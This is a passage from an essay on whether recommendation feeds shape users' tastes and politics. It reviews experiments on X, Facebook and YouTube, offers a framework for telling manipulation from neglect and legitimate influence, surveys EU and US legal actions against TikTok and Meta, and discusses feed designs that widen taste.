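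Suppose the algorithm leads a user to follow new activists, which moves her opinions by 0.10, and its ordering of posts adds another 0.02 while it is on. Someone who switches from the chronological feed to the algorithm moves by 0.12. Someone who has used the algorithm for years has already moved that far. When she switches it off, she still follows the activists, so her opinions move back by only 0.02. An experiment that only switched the algorithm off would find an effect close to zero, and people could easily conclude that the algorithm had never influenced anyone.

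The researchers checked part of this explanation by working out what people's chronological feeds contained at the end of the study. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm ended up with 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who never switched. The two groups had not differed in this way before the experiment. Studies in which people left Facebook altogether also fit the explanation, because leaving removes both the ranking and the accounts a person follows. One such study, in 2018, found that leaving reduced political polarization.

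Gauthier and colleagues never moved the newly switched users back to the chronological feed. Those users answered the final survey while the algorithm was still on, so the experiment doesn't show that their new opinions would have survived a return. The researchers infer lasting effects from the other group, whose opinions and followed accounts stayed the same after the algorithm was switched off. To test this directly, researchers would have to switch the algorithm on for seven weeks, switch it off again, and survey people some months later. The music and film studies mostly lacked this kind of follow-up too.

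### What this does to the earlier results

Each of the three Meta experiments took something away from existing Facebook or Instagram users. If those platforms work as X seems to, years of ranking had already helped determine which pages, groups and accounts these people followed. Both groups in each experiment had this history, so comparing them could not reveal its effect.

Garcia's conclusion holds despite this objection. There is good evidence, including the X experiment, that giving everybody a chronological feed for a few months would not calm a country's politics. But even if switching the algorithm off changed nothing, the algorithm may have changed people's politics earlier. The X experiment shows that the Facebook experiments would have had trouble detecting such a change, though not that one occurred.

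This objection applies less to Liu and colleagues' results because they added slant. Their participants had presumably used YouTube for years, but few can have spent those years watching videos about the minimum wage. The small difference in what people watched is the reason to be cautious about their null result. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' formula has the same limitation as an experiment that switches an algorithm off, because it treats whatever people have already become as their own preference.

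### Other explanations for the asymmetry

The people who switched the algorithm on came from the quarter of participants who had chosen the chronological feed, and they were somewhat older, better educated and more likely to use X for hard news than the other participants. The results held when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics. They acknowledge that the groups may still differ in ways a survey doesn't capture, such as a desire for control. Someone who has deliberately avoided the algorithm might react to it more strongly than someone who never thought about it.

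Many of these users had probably used the algorithm before they turned it off, because it was the default. If one encounter were enough to produce a lasting effect, they should already have had it, and switching the algorithm back on should have done little. One possible explanation is that X's algorithm had changed since they last used it, because the experiment began several months after Elon Musk bought the company. But an earlier study found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content, so his purchase can't be the whole explanation.

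Differences between the platforms may explain some of the contrast with Facebook. Political posts made up about half of what X users saw in either feed, and people use X for politics more than they use most other social media. X's algorithm also leaned toward one side, which makes it more likely to shift average opinion than an algorithm that promotes both sides equally. If a feed made left-wing users more left-wing and right-wing users more right-wing by the same amount, the average would not change, and researchers would have to measure how far apart users' views were to find the effect.

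The studies also measured different outcomes. Guess and colleagues studied a presidential election, when most people know which side they are on. Gauthier and colleagues asked about matters on which opinions were still forming, such as the criminal investigations into Trump. Both teams found that the choice of feed made no detectable difference to partisanship or polarization, the outcomes they both emphasized.

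The effect of longer exposure remains the most important unknown, with little evidence available. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) combined two large panel studies, one on the 2020 election and one on the coronavirus pandemic, with records of participants' online activity. Use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. This counts against a large, general effect on factual beliefs. But the study was observational, and it measured how much people used each platform, not how narrow their feeds were.

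### Effects on what people post

All these experiments compare users who draw on the same supply of posts and videos. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that the experiments therefore miss a second effect. A ranking system gives some messages more attention, the people who post learn what gets attention, and over time this changes the supply for everyone.

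Suppose that 20 percent of political posts on a platform were angry before it introduced ranking. The ranking algorithm favours angry posts, so people who want an audience write more of them, until the share is 35 percent. A researcher then moves half of a sample to a chronological feed. Those users see about 35 percent angry posts, while those who keep the ranked feed see perhaps 40 percent. The researcher finds a difference of 5 points, although ranking has raised the figure by 15 points for the first group and 20 for the second. Random assignment can't correct this, because it makes the groups alike in everything except the feed, and both are exposed to the change in what other people write.

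The political scientist Kevin Munger goes further and suggests that audiences' feedback to producers is by far the largest effect of social media. Liu and colleagues accept a milder version of the point and list the fixed supply of videos among the limits of their work. This adaptation by producers, which Stray and colleagues also noted, made a random feed an imperfect baseline.

Clementson's article is a commentary that offers an untested explanation of how small effects on individual readers could coexist with a large effect on public debate. But people could also use it to dismiss null results, since they can always say that the real harm lies in the supply. To avoid this, its defenders should say what they expect to find. For example, if a platform hid the counts of likes and replies from a random group of regular posters for six months, those posters should become less angry than the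 rest. Comparing similar countries where a platform introduced ranking at different times would test the effect on a whole population, though less conclusively.

### What weak replication licenses

The filter-bubble claim can fairly be said to have replicated weakly, but only in a loose sense. Strictly, replicating a study means repeating it to see whether the result holds. These researchers used different platforms, treatments and outcomes, so differing results don't necessarily mean that any of them made a mistake.

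The weak evidence for filter bubbles justifies a good deal of scepticism. Democrats on X saw more conservative posts with the algorithm than without it, which counts against the claim that personalized feeds seal most people off from opposing views. If YouTube drew ordinary viewers towards extremism, bots that followed its recommendations should have ended up with more extreme videos than the people they imitated, but they ended up with milder ones. Pariser's three claims were plausible in 2011, but there is now more evidence against them than for them as a description of what happens to most users.

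The filter-bubble research doesn't show that feeds have no influence. The X experiment found an influence without a bubble, because the algorithm showed conservative posts to everyone and the people it persuaded started following new accounts. A company that cited this research to show that its feed was harmless would be addressing only the claim that the feed creates bubbles, and not the broader claim that it influences users. An experiment can also fail to find an average effect when some people were affected. If one user in a hundred moved by one standard deviation and the rest didn't move, the average would move by 0.01 standard deviations, which none of these experiments could have detected.

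Political opinions are also a hard test of a recommender's influence. People hold them partly out of loyalty, hear them discussed everywhere, and can often tell when somebody is trying to change them. The documentary viewer's taste for long films isn't tied to a party, and probably nobody argues with him about clips. His taste might therefore be easier to shift than his vote, or a year of clips might have left it unchanged. An experiment on attitudes to the minimum wage can't show which, so judging his app requires evidence about him, or at least about people who use the same app in the same way.

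## Reaching a verdict on a particular feed

An investigator who wants to judge one feed can put the questions in a fixed order:

1. What changed, or failed to change when the person wanted it to?
2. Against which baseline?
3. Did the system's objective reward the change?
4. By what route did it come about?
5. Does the person endorse it, knowing the route?
6. How easily can she undo it?

The seven questions about legitimacy mostly belong under the route and the endorsement. Endorsement comes late because the documentary viewer can't approve or disapprove of what his homepage did until somebody finds out and tells him.

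The answers support one of three verdicts. A feed manipulates a user if it influences her through a weakness or because she doesn't notice, and the system picks items because this works. It neglects her interests if it works against something she wants because the system gives that little or no weight. Its influence is legitimate if she could see what it offered, could refuse it, and accepts the result once she knows how it came about.

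### Four cases

The table applies the questions to the three invented users and to X's feed in 2023.

| Question | Pop listener | Documentary viewer | Language learner | X in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | She likes jazz and can explain why | He watches only clips, and may or may not like long films less | Nothing, although she wanted to change | Opinions on some current issues, and which accounts people followed |
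| Baseline | Random feed | Random feed | A feed that supported her plan | Chronological feed |
| Did the objective reward it? | Perhaps, if jazz keeps her subscribed | It rewarded his taps, and the narrowing only if it looked far ahead | Yes, because she watches more sitcoms | It rewarded engagement, with no evidence that it rewarded new opinions |
| Route | Records she could see and skip | A homepage that changed without his noticing | Sitcoms offered openly when she was tired | Posts by activists, some of whom users then followed |
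| Endorsement | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Nobody has asked him | No | Unknown for the opinions, lukewarm for the political posts |
| Undoing it | Easy | Untested | Easy for one evening, slow for the feed | Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect in seven weeks |
| Verdict | Legitimate influence | Neglect, provisionally | Neglect | Neglect in choosing political posts, manipulation not shown |

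The pop listener's verdict is the most secure, even though her taste moved further from the baseline than the documentary viewer's. Somebody should still tell her that the service may have queued jazz to keep her subscribed, and ask whether that bothers her. She probably won't mind, because what she hears in a bass line doesn't depend on why the record was in her queue.

The verdict on the documentary viewer's feed could go either way. Neglect is the best provisional answer, because he used to like long films and the app stopped offering them based only on his taps. If he learns what happened and is glad to be rid of documentaries, the influence was legitimate. If the app had learned to exploit his tiredness, it was manipulation. An investigator with the logs could check for this by comparing his homepage late on weekday evenings with his homepage on Saturday mornings. If clips dominate only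 at night, and he chooses long films when he is rested, the app is probably exploiting his tiredness.

We can judge the language learner's feed without estimating how much French film she would have come to enjoy with a better one. The feed gave her wish no weight, whether or not she would have succeeded. The estimate is needed to measure how much she lost.

The evidence on X comes from different groups of people. The experiment that switched the algorithm on provides the baseline. The closest measure of endorsement comes from Milli and colleagues' audit from earlier the same year, in which users rated the algorithm's political tweets slightly lower than chronological ones. That rating and a formula dominated by predicted engagement support a verdict of neglect. The verdict is modest because the difference was small and some users surely liked what they got.

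Manipulation would require more than a change of opinion. The feed could have exploited annoyance as a weakness, given how heavily its formula weighted replies. But some of the people whose opinions changed may have read an activist's argument and found it convincing, as ordinarily happens in politics. The experiment can't distinguish them from people the feed merely wore down, and nobody explained the ranking to participants and then asked whether they stood by their new opinions.

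### Changing one fact

Suppose the music service queued jazz because jazz costs it less. Each full play earns 0.5 cents, and the service pays 0.4 cents in royalties for pop and 0.2 cents for jazz. The listener has a 0.6 chance of finishing a pop song and a 0.3 chance of finishing a jazz record.

- Pop: 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.06 cents per slot
- Jazz: 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.09 cents per slot

The service would queue jazz even though she is half as likely to play it through. That alone doesn't change the verdict, since supermarkets also put their most profitable cereal at eye level, and she could still skip the records. The verdict changes if the service tells her that the records are the best match for her taste. The MovieLens experiment suggests that people treat a recommendation as information about what they will enjoy, so she might give jazz many more chances because she wrongly believed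 it was chosen to suit her taste. The service would then have manipulated her, although she'd have no reason to give up jazz.

Suppose instead that the documentary viewer had asked for shorter videos. If he asked in January, before his homepage changed, the app did what he wanted and the influence was legitimate. If he asked in November, after ten months of clips, his request is much weaker evidence of legitimacy, because the clips may have produced it. What he asked for also matters. If he wanted something shorter than a two-hour film, he may have meant half an hour, and the app should have asked him before recommending two-minute videos.

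The language learner's case gets worse if she had told the app what she wanted. Her feed might give each title one point per predicted minute of viewing, 22 for a sitcom and 12 for a French film, and a setting called "more French films" might add 12 points. French films would then score 24 and rank first. If she turns them off early on tired evenings, the prediction falls from 12 minutes to 8, their score drops to 20, and sitcoms rank first again even though the setting is still on.

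Although no one at the company decided to override her, the company had her wish on record and let viewing time outweigh it, so it can no longer claim ignorance. That is a more serious kind of neglect. It becomes manipulation if the system learns to bring the sitcoms back specifically on evenings when she is too tired to object.

### When the answers conflict or the data are missing

A person can sincerely endorse a taste she acquired by a bad route, as Beth did after the brainwashing. In such cases it is best to judge the feed and the taste separately. The route determines whether the feed manipulated her, and her later approval doesn't excuse the feed. She can decide whether to keep the taste, preferably after learning how she got it.

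The opposite conflict is more common. Someone spends a weekend watching a series that her feed openly recommended, and later regrets it. Regret alone doesn't make the influence illegitimate, since people regret books and parties too. If she tells the app about her regret and it keeps recommending similar series, she has grounds to complain of neglect.

Missing answers limit what an investigator can claim. Without a baseline, nobody can say that the feed changed a person's taste, though the route may still be objectionable. Without knowing the system's objective, an outsider can only infer from the recommendations what it rewards. And if nobody has asked the person, the investigator usually can't decide between a verdict of neglect and one of legitimate influence.

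The company has or can collect most of the missing data, since it keeps the logs, can leave a random group on another feed, and can ask its users. If it never looked, the lack of evidence shouldn't protect it from a finding of neglect. But failing to look doesn't prove manipulation, which depends on what the system did.

How long to wait for better evidence depends partly on how easily a person can undo a change. Putting a few documentaries back on a homepage is easy and carries little risk, so a suspicion is reason enough to try it. If the change may be permanent, waiting for a year-long experiment could be the worse mistake.

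### Duties in European law

The EU's Digital Services Act contains the most relevant duties. Article 34 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, the serious risks their design creates, including risks to users' physical and mental wellbeing. The assessment expressly covers recommender systems. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. These are duties of care, so a platform can breach them through neglect. A regulator doesn't have to show that the company meant to influence anyone, or that any particular user's taste changed.

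Two other articles deal with control. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing them. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer, for each recommender, at least one version that doesn't use profiling.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to banning manipulation. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

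An ordinary feed would be hard to bring under the Act's ban, even though the Act's definition of an AI system includes software that generates recommendations and, according to its preamble, the provider need not have intended the harm. A row of clips isn't subliminal, the Act doesn't list ordinary tiredness as a vulnerability, and losing interest in documentaries is unlikely to count as significant harm.

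### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, has applied the act's risk duties to addictive design. In February 2026 it published a preliminary finding against TikTok over infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalized recommender. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), these features put users into an "autopilot mode" that may weaken their self-control. The Commission also objected that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night, and that users could easily dismiss its screen-time tools. TikTok called the findings "categorically false", according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*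 (2026).

In July, the European Commission made a similar finding against Meta. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) calls for autoplay and infinite scroll to be off by default and for a less "engagement-oriented" recommender. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) describes the legal basis as contestable and says the decision makes more sense as strategy and symbolism.

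A further finding against TikTok, on 6 November, is the most relevant to the questions about taste. It concerns "rabbit holes", by which the Commission means more and more of the same material, such as videos about sadness or body image. The rabbit holes Zeynep Tufekci described led to ever more extreme videos, so the evidence against that escalation doesn't count against this finding.

Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* reports the Commission's preliminary view that TikTok's algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit requests to see less of something. So pressing "not interested" may not change the feed, which is almost exactly what happened with the language learner's setting. According to Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026), which relies on Politico, the Commission had never before treated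 an engagement-based recommendation model as a breach. TikTok rejected this finding too, saying it misrepresented how the platform works.

All three findings remain preliminary. The companies can reply, and the Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover if it confirms the finding. By early December 2026, the Commission had made 20 preliminary findings under the Act and fined three companies, Temu, AliExpress and X, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. X's €120 million fine was for its blue checkmarks, advertising archive and access to data, not its ranking. Meta settled a different case at the end of November by promising easier reporting of illegal content, but TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* notes that the case over addictive design continues.

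### The American trials

In the United States, the main dispute is about injuries to young people. Federal law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs have sued over features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Thousands of these suits are pending, and courts are trying a few first as tests for the rest.

In the first test case, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 and awarded a young woman $6 million. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

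A second Los Angeles trial never got past jury selection. Two teenagers, known as S.J. and K.D.B., had sued four companies. TikTok and YouTube settled before the trial, and Meta settled with K.D.B. two days after jury selection began (*Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, The Korea Times, 2026). Snap settled on 2 November (*Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*, Law360). A federal trial of school districts' claims is still to come, and in November the parties were arguing over who may testify (Atkins, *TikTok Backs School District In MDL Trial Witness Fight*, 2026).

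State governments have obtained much larger sums. In August, Meta settled with nearly every state and territory and agreed to change Instagram and Facebook for teenagers. TechCentral.ie's article puts the amount at nearly $16.7 billion, while The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026) puts it at more than $18 billion. In New Mexico, a jury found Meta liable for harms to children, which led to $942 million in penalties. In October, a New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty in a separate matter about data privacy and hate speech.

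These results are weaker evidence about feeds than the sums suggest. A settlement doesn't establish that a design was unlawful, and the one Los Angeles verdict is under appeal. The plaintiffs were also very young when they started, and K.D.B. says she began using YouTube at three. An adult whose complaint was a change in taste, such as losing interest in documentaries, would have trouble finding a lawyer to take the case.

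### What the legal tests cover

Negligence in California requires a failure to take reasonable care that was a substantial factor in causing the injury. The table compares this test with the two European ones.

| Legal test | Questions it covers | Questions it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, risk duties | What the objective rewards, the route, and how easily users can regain control | A baseline for any one person, and whether she endorses the change |
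| AI Act, ban on manipulative techniques | The baseline, because she must have decided differently as a result, and the route | Endorsement and undoing, with the objective optional because an effect is enough |
| Negligence in California | The baseline, through causation, and whether the design was careless | Whether users endorse a change of taste, and whether they can undo it |

The legal tests also require harm, or at least a serious risk of it, which the six questions don't mention. This excludes most changes of taste. The language learner has a good complaint against her feed but hardly a legal one, since the sitcoms haven't harmed her. The tests can also apply to feeds that their users approve of. A teenager may sincerely endorse her interest in extreme dieting and know exactly why her feed is full of it, and the Commission could still require the platform to reduce the risk.

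None of the tests depends on whether users endorse their tastes, which a regulator could hardly establish for millions of people. But a law that leaves this out can't distinguish the pop listener's year from the documentary viewer's if neither person was harmed.

On 11 November the Commission published its proposed Digital Fairness Act. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that the act would let people switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal. Several members of the Parliament object that an off switch hidden in the settings leaves the whole burden on the user, and the Social Democrats there want non-personalized recommendations to be the default.

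Low use of the existing switch gives them some support. An unnamed Commission official told Politico, according to Infobae, that only 0.2 percent of TikTok users choose the feed without personalization. Many of the others may be happy with the personalized feed, or may have tried the alternative and found it dull. But the documentary viewer wouldn't think to look for a switch until he noticed what had happened to his homepage.

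## Changing a feed so that it widens taste without steering it

Suppose an engineer at the documentary viewer's app wants to improve his homepage without relying on him to find and change a setting. She has to decide what the models predict, what the system is rewarded for, what it recommends outside his known taste, what he can set himself, and what the company checks after launch.

### Predicting what people are glad they watched

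A company can ask a sample of users whether they want more posts like the one they just saw, or ask them a day later whether they are glad they watched a video. Engineers then train a model to predict how any user would answer about any item, and add that prediction to the ranking formula.

Suppose the viewer has a 0.50 chance of tapping a clip and a 0.45 chance of tapping a documentary. If he taps, the chance that he is glad the next day that he did is 0.3 for the clip and 0.8 for the documentary. Ranking by taps puts the clip first. Ranking by the chance that he both taps and is glad puts the documentary first, by 0.36 to 0.15. With the second ranking, the company gets a tenth fewer taps in that slot.

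The closest real evidence comes from Milli and colleagues, who re-ranked tweets by users' stated preferences. This made feeds less angry but more one-sided. Nobody used the re-ranked feed, so the audit couldn't measure how much engagement would have fallen.

Asking people whether they were satisfied should help with videos that they watch and then regret. It helps less once a feed has changed what satisfies them, since after a year of clips the viewer may be glad to watch another. It can also work against acquired tastes. The pop listener is unlikely to have said she was glad to have heard her first few jazz records.

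### Asking what people want to like

A satisfaction survey would also miss the language learner's wish to enjoy French films. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could show a user the preferences it has inferred, with examples from her history, and let her correct them. If someone has watched several 1970s musicals but says they don't reflect her taste, the system can treat them as an anomaly. The learner could confirm that she likes sitcoms but say that she would like to watch fewer of them.

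They also propose asking for consent before showing something likely to change a user's preferences. They base this on film classification, which warns people about a film's content before they watch. But this consent would require predicting how the user will change, which a film label doesn't do. One clip hardly changes anybody, so users would have to consent to a year of clips, and nobody can yet reliably tell them how that would change them.

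A more ordinary problem is that few people answer questions about their tastes. In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) showed some participants a banner about the benefits of news for two weeks, and only 12.7 percent of them clicked its button. A question about tastes is a different request, but it also interrupts someone who came to watch videos.

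Suppose 12.7 percent of the app's users answer a question about long films, and 60 percent of them want more. If only 20 percent of those who didn't answer want more, the true figure for all users is about 25 percent, and the survey's result is more than double that. The company could get a more accurate average by reminding or paying a small random sample until nearly everyone in it replies. It still wouldn't know what a particular silent user wants and, as Brown argued, it can't learn that from her clicks either.

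It seems safer to apply each answer only to the person who gave it, but this has a drawback too. If the learner would watch a sitcom for 22 minutes and a French film for 12, the company loses 10 minutes of viewing each time it honours her wish. I know of no field test that measures this loss across a whole platform.

### Removing the gain from changing people

Even with better predictions, a system that optimizes over a long horizon can score higher by making people easier to please. Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives remove that incentive by scoring each action using the preferences the user would have developed under a default policy.

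They illustrate the method with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with the path-specific objective scores its options as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short way. Similarly, a music service built this way would still recommend jazz to the pop listener if a friend had got her interested in it.

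Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in a content-recommendation simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click come back more often, and all users grow fonder of whatever they are shown. The researchers tried three defaults: random recommendations, a simple rule for how tastes drift, and fixed tastes. All three slowed the drift in users' preferences by similar amounts, didn't meaningfully reduce accuracy, and added less than 15 percent to training time.

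So the method gave up little in that simulation, whereas Carroll and colleagues' penalized objective reduced engagement by about 30 percent in theirs. The loss won't always be small, as in the ice-cream example, where the agent loses 9 of its 10 points because nearly all of its reward came from pushing someone.

Preferences still drifted in the simulation, and drifted somewhat even when recommendations were completely random. Accurate systems caused more drift because they showed people the same topics more often. The method therefore does little for the documentary viewer if his app is myopic, because it never had an incentive to change his preferences. It doesn't help the language learner either, because a system without that incentive also has no incentive to help her change.

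Someone also has to decide what the system may influence. Farquhar and colleagues protected users' preferences but let the system influence their loyalty, on the view that a company may fairly earn loyalty through good service. On a real app, people also come back out of habit. If the designer doesn't protect users' habits too, the system can still gain by making the app harder to stop using.

### Making room for the unfamiliar

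An app can't learn that someone would enjoy something it never shows him. Exploration means giving some slots to items whose appeal is uncertain. Suppose the viewer's chance of tapping a documentary recovers from 0.25 to 0.60 over a holiday. If the app then showed him one documentary an evening for ten evenings, he would tap about six, compared with two or three at the old rate, which would give the app evidence that his interest had recovered.

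A company can measure how much exploration reduces engagement by giving exploration slots to a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. The result depends on how long the company waits. Suppose a music service fills 20 slots an evening, and each song has a 0.5 chance of being played in full, so a listener averages 10 full plays. Giving one slot to unfamiliar music with a 0.2 chance lowers the average to 9.7, or by 3 percent. Over 100 evenings, that is 30 fewer full plays per listener.

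Suppose that by then one listener in ten has found a style that she plays 70% of the time, and the service gives it five slots. She now plays one more song an evening, so the average gain across all listeners is 0.1 songs. If the service stops exploring then, it needs another 300 evenings to recover the 30 lost plays. A three-month trial would have shown only the loss. A count of plays also doesn't measure what the discovery is worth to the listener.

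The service also has to decide when to stop recommending music that a listener skips. If it had dropped jazz after one skip, the pop listener would never have come to like it, but it would become a nuisance if it never stopped.

Yu and colleagues' experiment is the best field evidence on how people respond when a feed offers more of something they rarely watch. They recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users and analysed the 1,188 who watched enough videos during the study. For two weeks, a browser extension played a news video in the background every ten minutes while a participant's browser was open. The videos came from 39 outlets that expert ratings judged reliable and not strongly partisan, with one from the left and one from the right for every two from the centre. YouTube's recommender treated them as part of the participant's viewing history.

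| Share of videos that were news, nudged group | Week before | During the nudge | Week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 7.9% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| Watched | 4.5% | 18.7% | 8.7% |

In the control group, the share of news watched fell from 4.2 to 3.6 percent. Changing the recommendations worked, but people who saw the banner reminder watched no more news than the control group.

The recommendations also became more politically varied. On a scale where 0 is the midpoint and positive numbers are conservative, the average slant of YouTube's recommendations to very conservative participants fell from 0.35 before the nudge to 0.24 afterwards. The slant of what they watched fell from 0.59 to 0.46, so they were still choosing more partisan videos than YouTube recommended. The later figures are less certain because fewer people were active in the final week.

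The nudge did not appear to reduce engagement. Nudged participants didn't watch fewer videos or spend less time on YouTube than the control group, and they were active on about 0.5 more days on average during the two weeks.

Watching more news had no detectable effect on how much people participated in politics, how accurately they judged true and false claims, or how they felt about the other party. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on viewing, because it relates people's answers to how much news they watched, which was partly their own choice, and covers only two weeks.

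The experiment doesn't show that anyone acquired a taste for news. In the week after the nudge, YouTube recommended as much news as before, but participants watched less than half as much of it. For most of them that week included Christmas or New Year, when there is less news and people may want a break from it. But the drop might have been smaller if they had come to like news for its own sake.

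### Letting users edit their profile

A user who could see what the system believed about her could set the amount of unfamiliar material herself. Choi and Lee (2026), in *Tasteply*, built a prototype for the social network Bluesky that displays a person's interests as points on a map. The software groups the posts she has liked, and she can rearrange the groups to suit the occasions on which she reads them. Moving a cursor between the points blends those interests in her feed. A slider controls how far her general taste, meaning whatever the groups don't capture, affects the result:

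Score = (match with cursor position) × (match with general taste)^γ

The slider sets γ. Suppose one post scores 0.8 for matching her position and 0.5 for matching her general taste, while another scores 0.6 and 0.9. With γ at 0, general taste has no effect and the first post ranks higher, 0.8 to 0.6. With γ at 1, the second ranks higher, 0.54 to 0.40.

Choi and Lee tried it with five human-computer interaction researchers, who each explored a feed for 15 minutes and then gave an interview. When browsing without a goal, participants cared more about how much unfamiliar material appeared than about choosing particular posts. One wanted a niche interest to appear only now and then among lighter posts. Another, who was looking for specific information, saw little use in blending and could barely tell nearby positions apart.

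A 15-minute test with five experts can show that a design is usable, but not whether ordinary users would use the controls after the first week. The study didn't measure engagement. Few TikTok users choose the feed without personalization, which is some reason to doubt that they would.

One participant suggested that a like or click should update only the interests in use at the time. This would help the language learner, because the sitcoms she taps when she's tired on a Tuesday would no longer push French films off her Saturday feed. But Tasteply builds its map from posts that a person has already liked, so a taste she hopes to acquire isn't on the map and she couldn't move towards it.

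A user without such controls can still click less. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model a user who lowers her chance of clicking whenever her opinion has moved too far from where it began. Suppose her friends have no influence, and after each click her new opinion is the sum of half her original one, 0.3 of her latest one and 0.2 of what the feed recommends. If she starts at 0, the feed always recommends 1 and she always clicks, her opinion settles at about 0.29. If she then stops clicking, it falls to 0.11 after one step and 0.04 after two.

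The user's self-defence hurts the platform, because under some conditions her chance of clicking falls towards zero. That gives a company a commercial reason to offer better controls. But the model is theoretical, and it assumes that she remembers what her tastes were and drifts back to them once she stops clicking. That assumption may not hold for the documentary viewer, who didn't notice that his tastes had changed.

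### What to check after launch

If users don't notice a change, the company has to look for it, and its usual figures may not be enough. An experiment on X shows why. The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, and *Science* published the study in November 2025.

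The team recruited 1,256 American X users, all Democrats or Republicans, in the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The model flagged any post with at least four. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved flagged posts down some people's feeds and added flagged posts to others'. Each group had its own control group.

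| Change to the feed | Warmth towards the other party, 0–100 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer flagged posts | +2.11 | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More flagged posts | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts to about three years of change in American partisan feeling. The comparison makes a two-point shift sound larger than it is, because the national average moves slowly. The confidence intervals also nearly reach zero. Still, the two experiments produced shifts in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts affect how people feel. Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, a news release from the journal's publisher, says it is unknown whether the effects last.

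According to the preprint, neither change had a significant effect on engagement. People who saw fewer flagged posts had 1.49 sessions a day on X, compared with 1.53 in their control group. They liked 4.15 percent of posts, compared with 4.96, and reposted 0.46 percent, compared with 0.74. These differences could be due to chance, but the gap in likes is about 16 percent, which a company would care about if it were real. Piccardi and colleagues acknowledge that a larger study might find a small drop in engagement.

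An engineer who watched only those figures could have concluded that nothing important had changed. The researchers had to ask people how they felt to find the effect. A company could keep a random group of users on the old feed and ask small samples of people on the old and new feeds whether they are glad they watched what they did, how they feel about other people, and how much they enjoy unfamiliar things.

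Such monitoring can also go wrong. If the company tests 20 outcomes at the 5 percent significance level, it should expect about one false alarm even when the change had no effect. If it rewards staff for improving the survey answers, they may learn to ask the questions when users are likely to answer favorably. And the effects on what people post could take longer to appear than any trial the company is willing to run.

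### Whether widening is also steering

A designer who adds news, jazz or French films to a feed has a view about what people should try, so she may seem to have replaced one kind of steering with another. Yu and colleagues accept that their experiment rests on an ideal of what citizens should watch. They compare a feed that only follows people's wishes to serving ice cream for breakfast and cake for dinner. They argue that promoting reliable news is uncontroversial as long as nobody bans or demotes other news. But a homepage has limited space, so promoting one video means demoting another.

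Their own survey supports a better defence of the nudge. Before the experiment, participants agreed, at an average of 4.05 out of 5, that news and politics are important to watch, for society and for themselves. Some presumably said so because it was the respectable answer, but for those who meant it, the nudge made it easier to do something they already endorsed.

The designer can also point out that the engagement-based feed was already influencing people, but that doesn't justify whatever influence she likes. Whether her influence is better depends largely on whether she discloses it, whether users can reverse it, and who chose its aim.

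Disclosure matters because people can't refuse what they don't know about. In the X experiment, 74.2 percent of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience. One of the researchers, Chenyan Jia, says in Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power* that the team avoided removing any posts because of concerns about censorship. The participants had agreed to take part in a study, but a company that quietly did the same to everyone would be changing how people feel about their opponents without letting them object, even if most would have welcomed the result. Telling people isn't always enough, since Ashton and Franklin think people can be manipulated even when they know it is happening.

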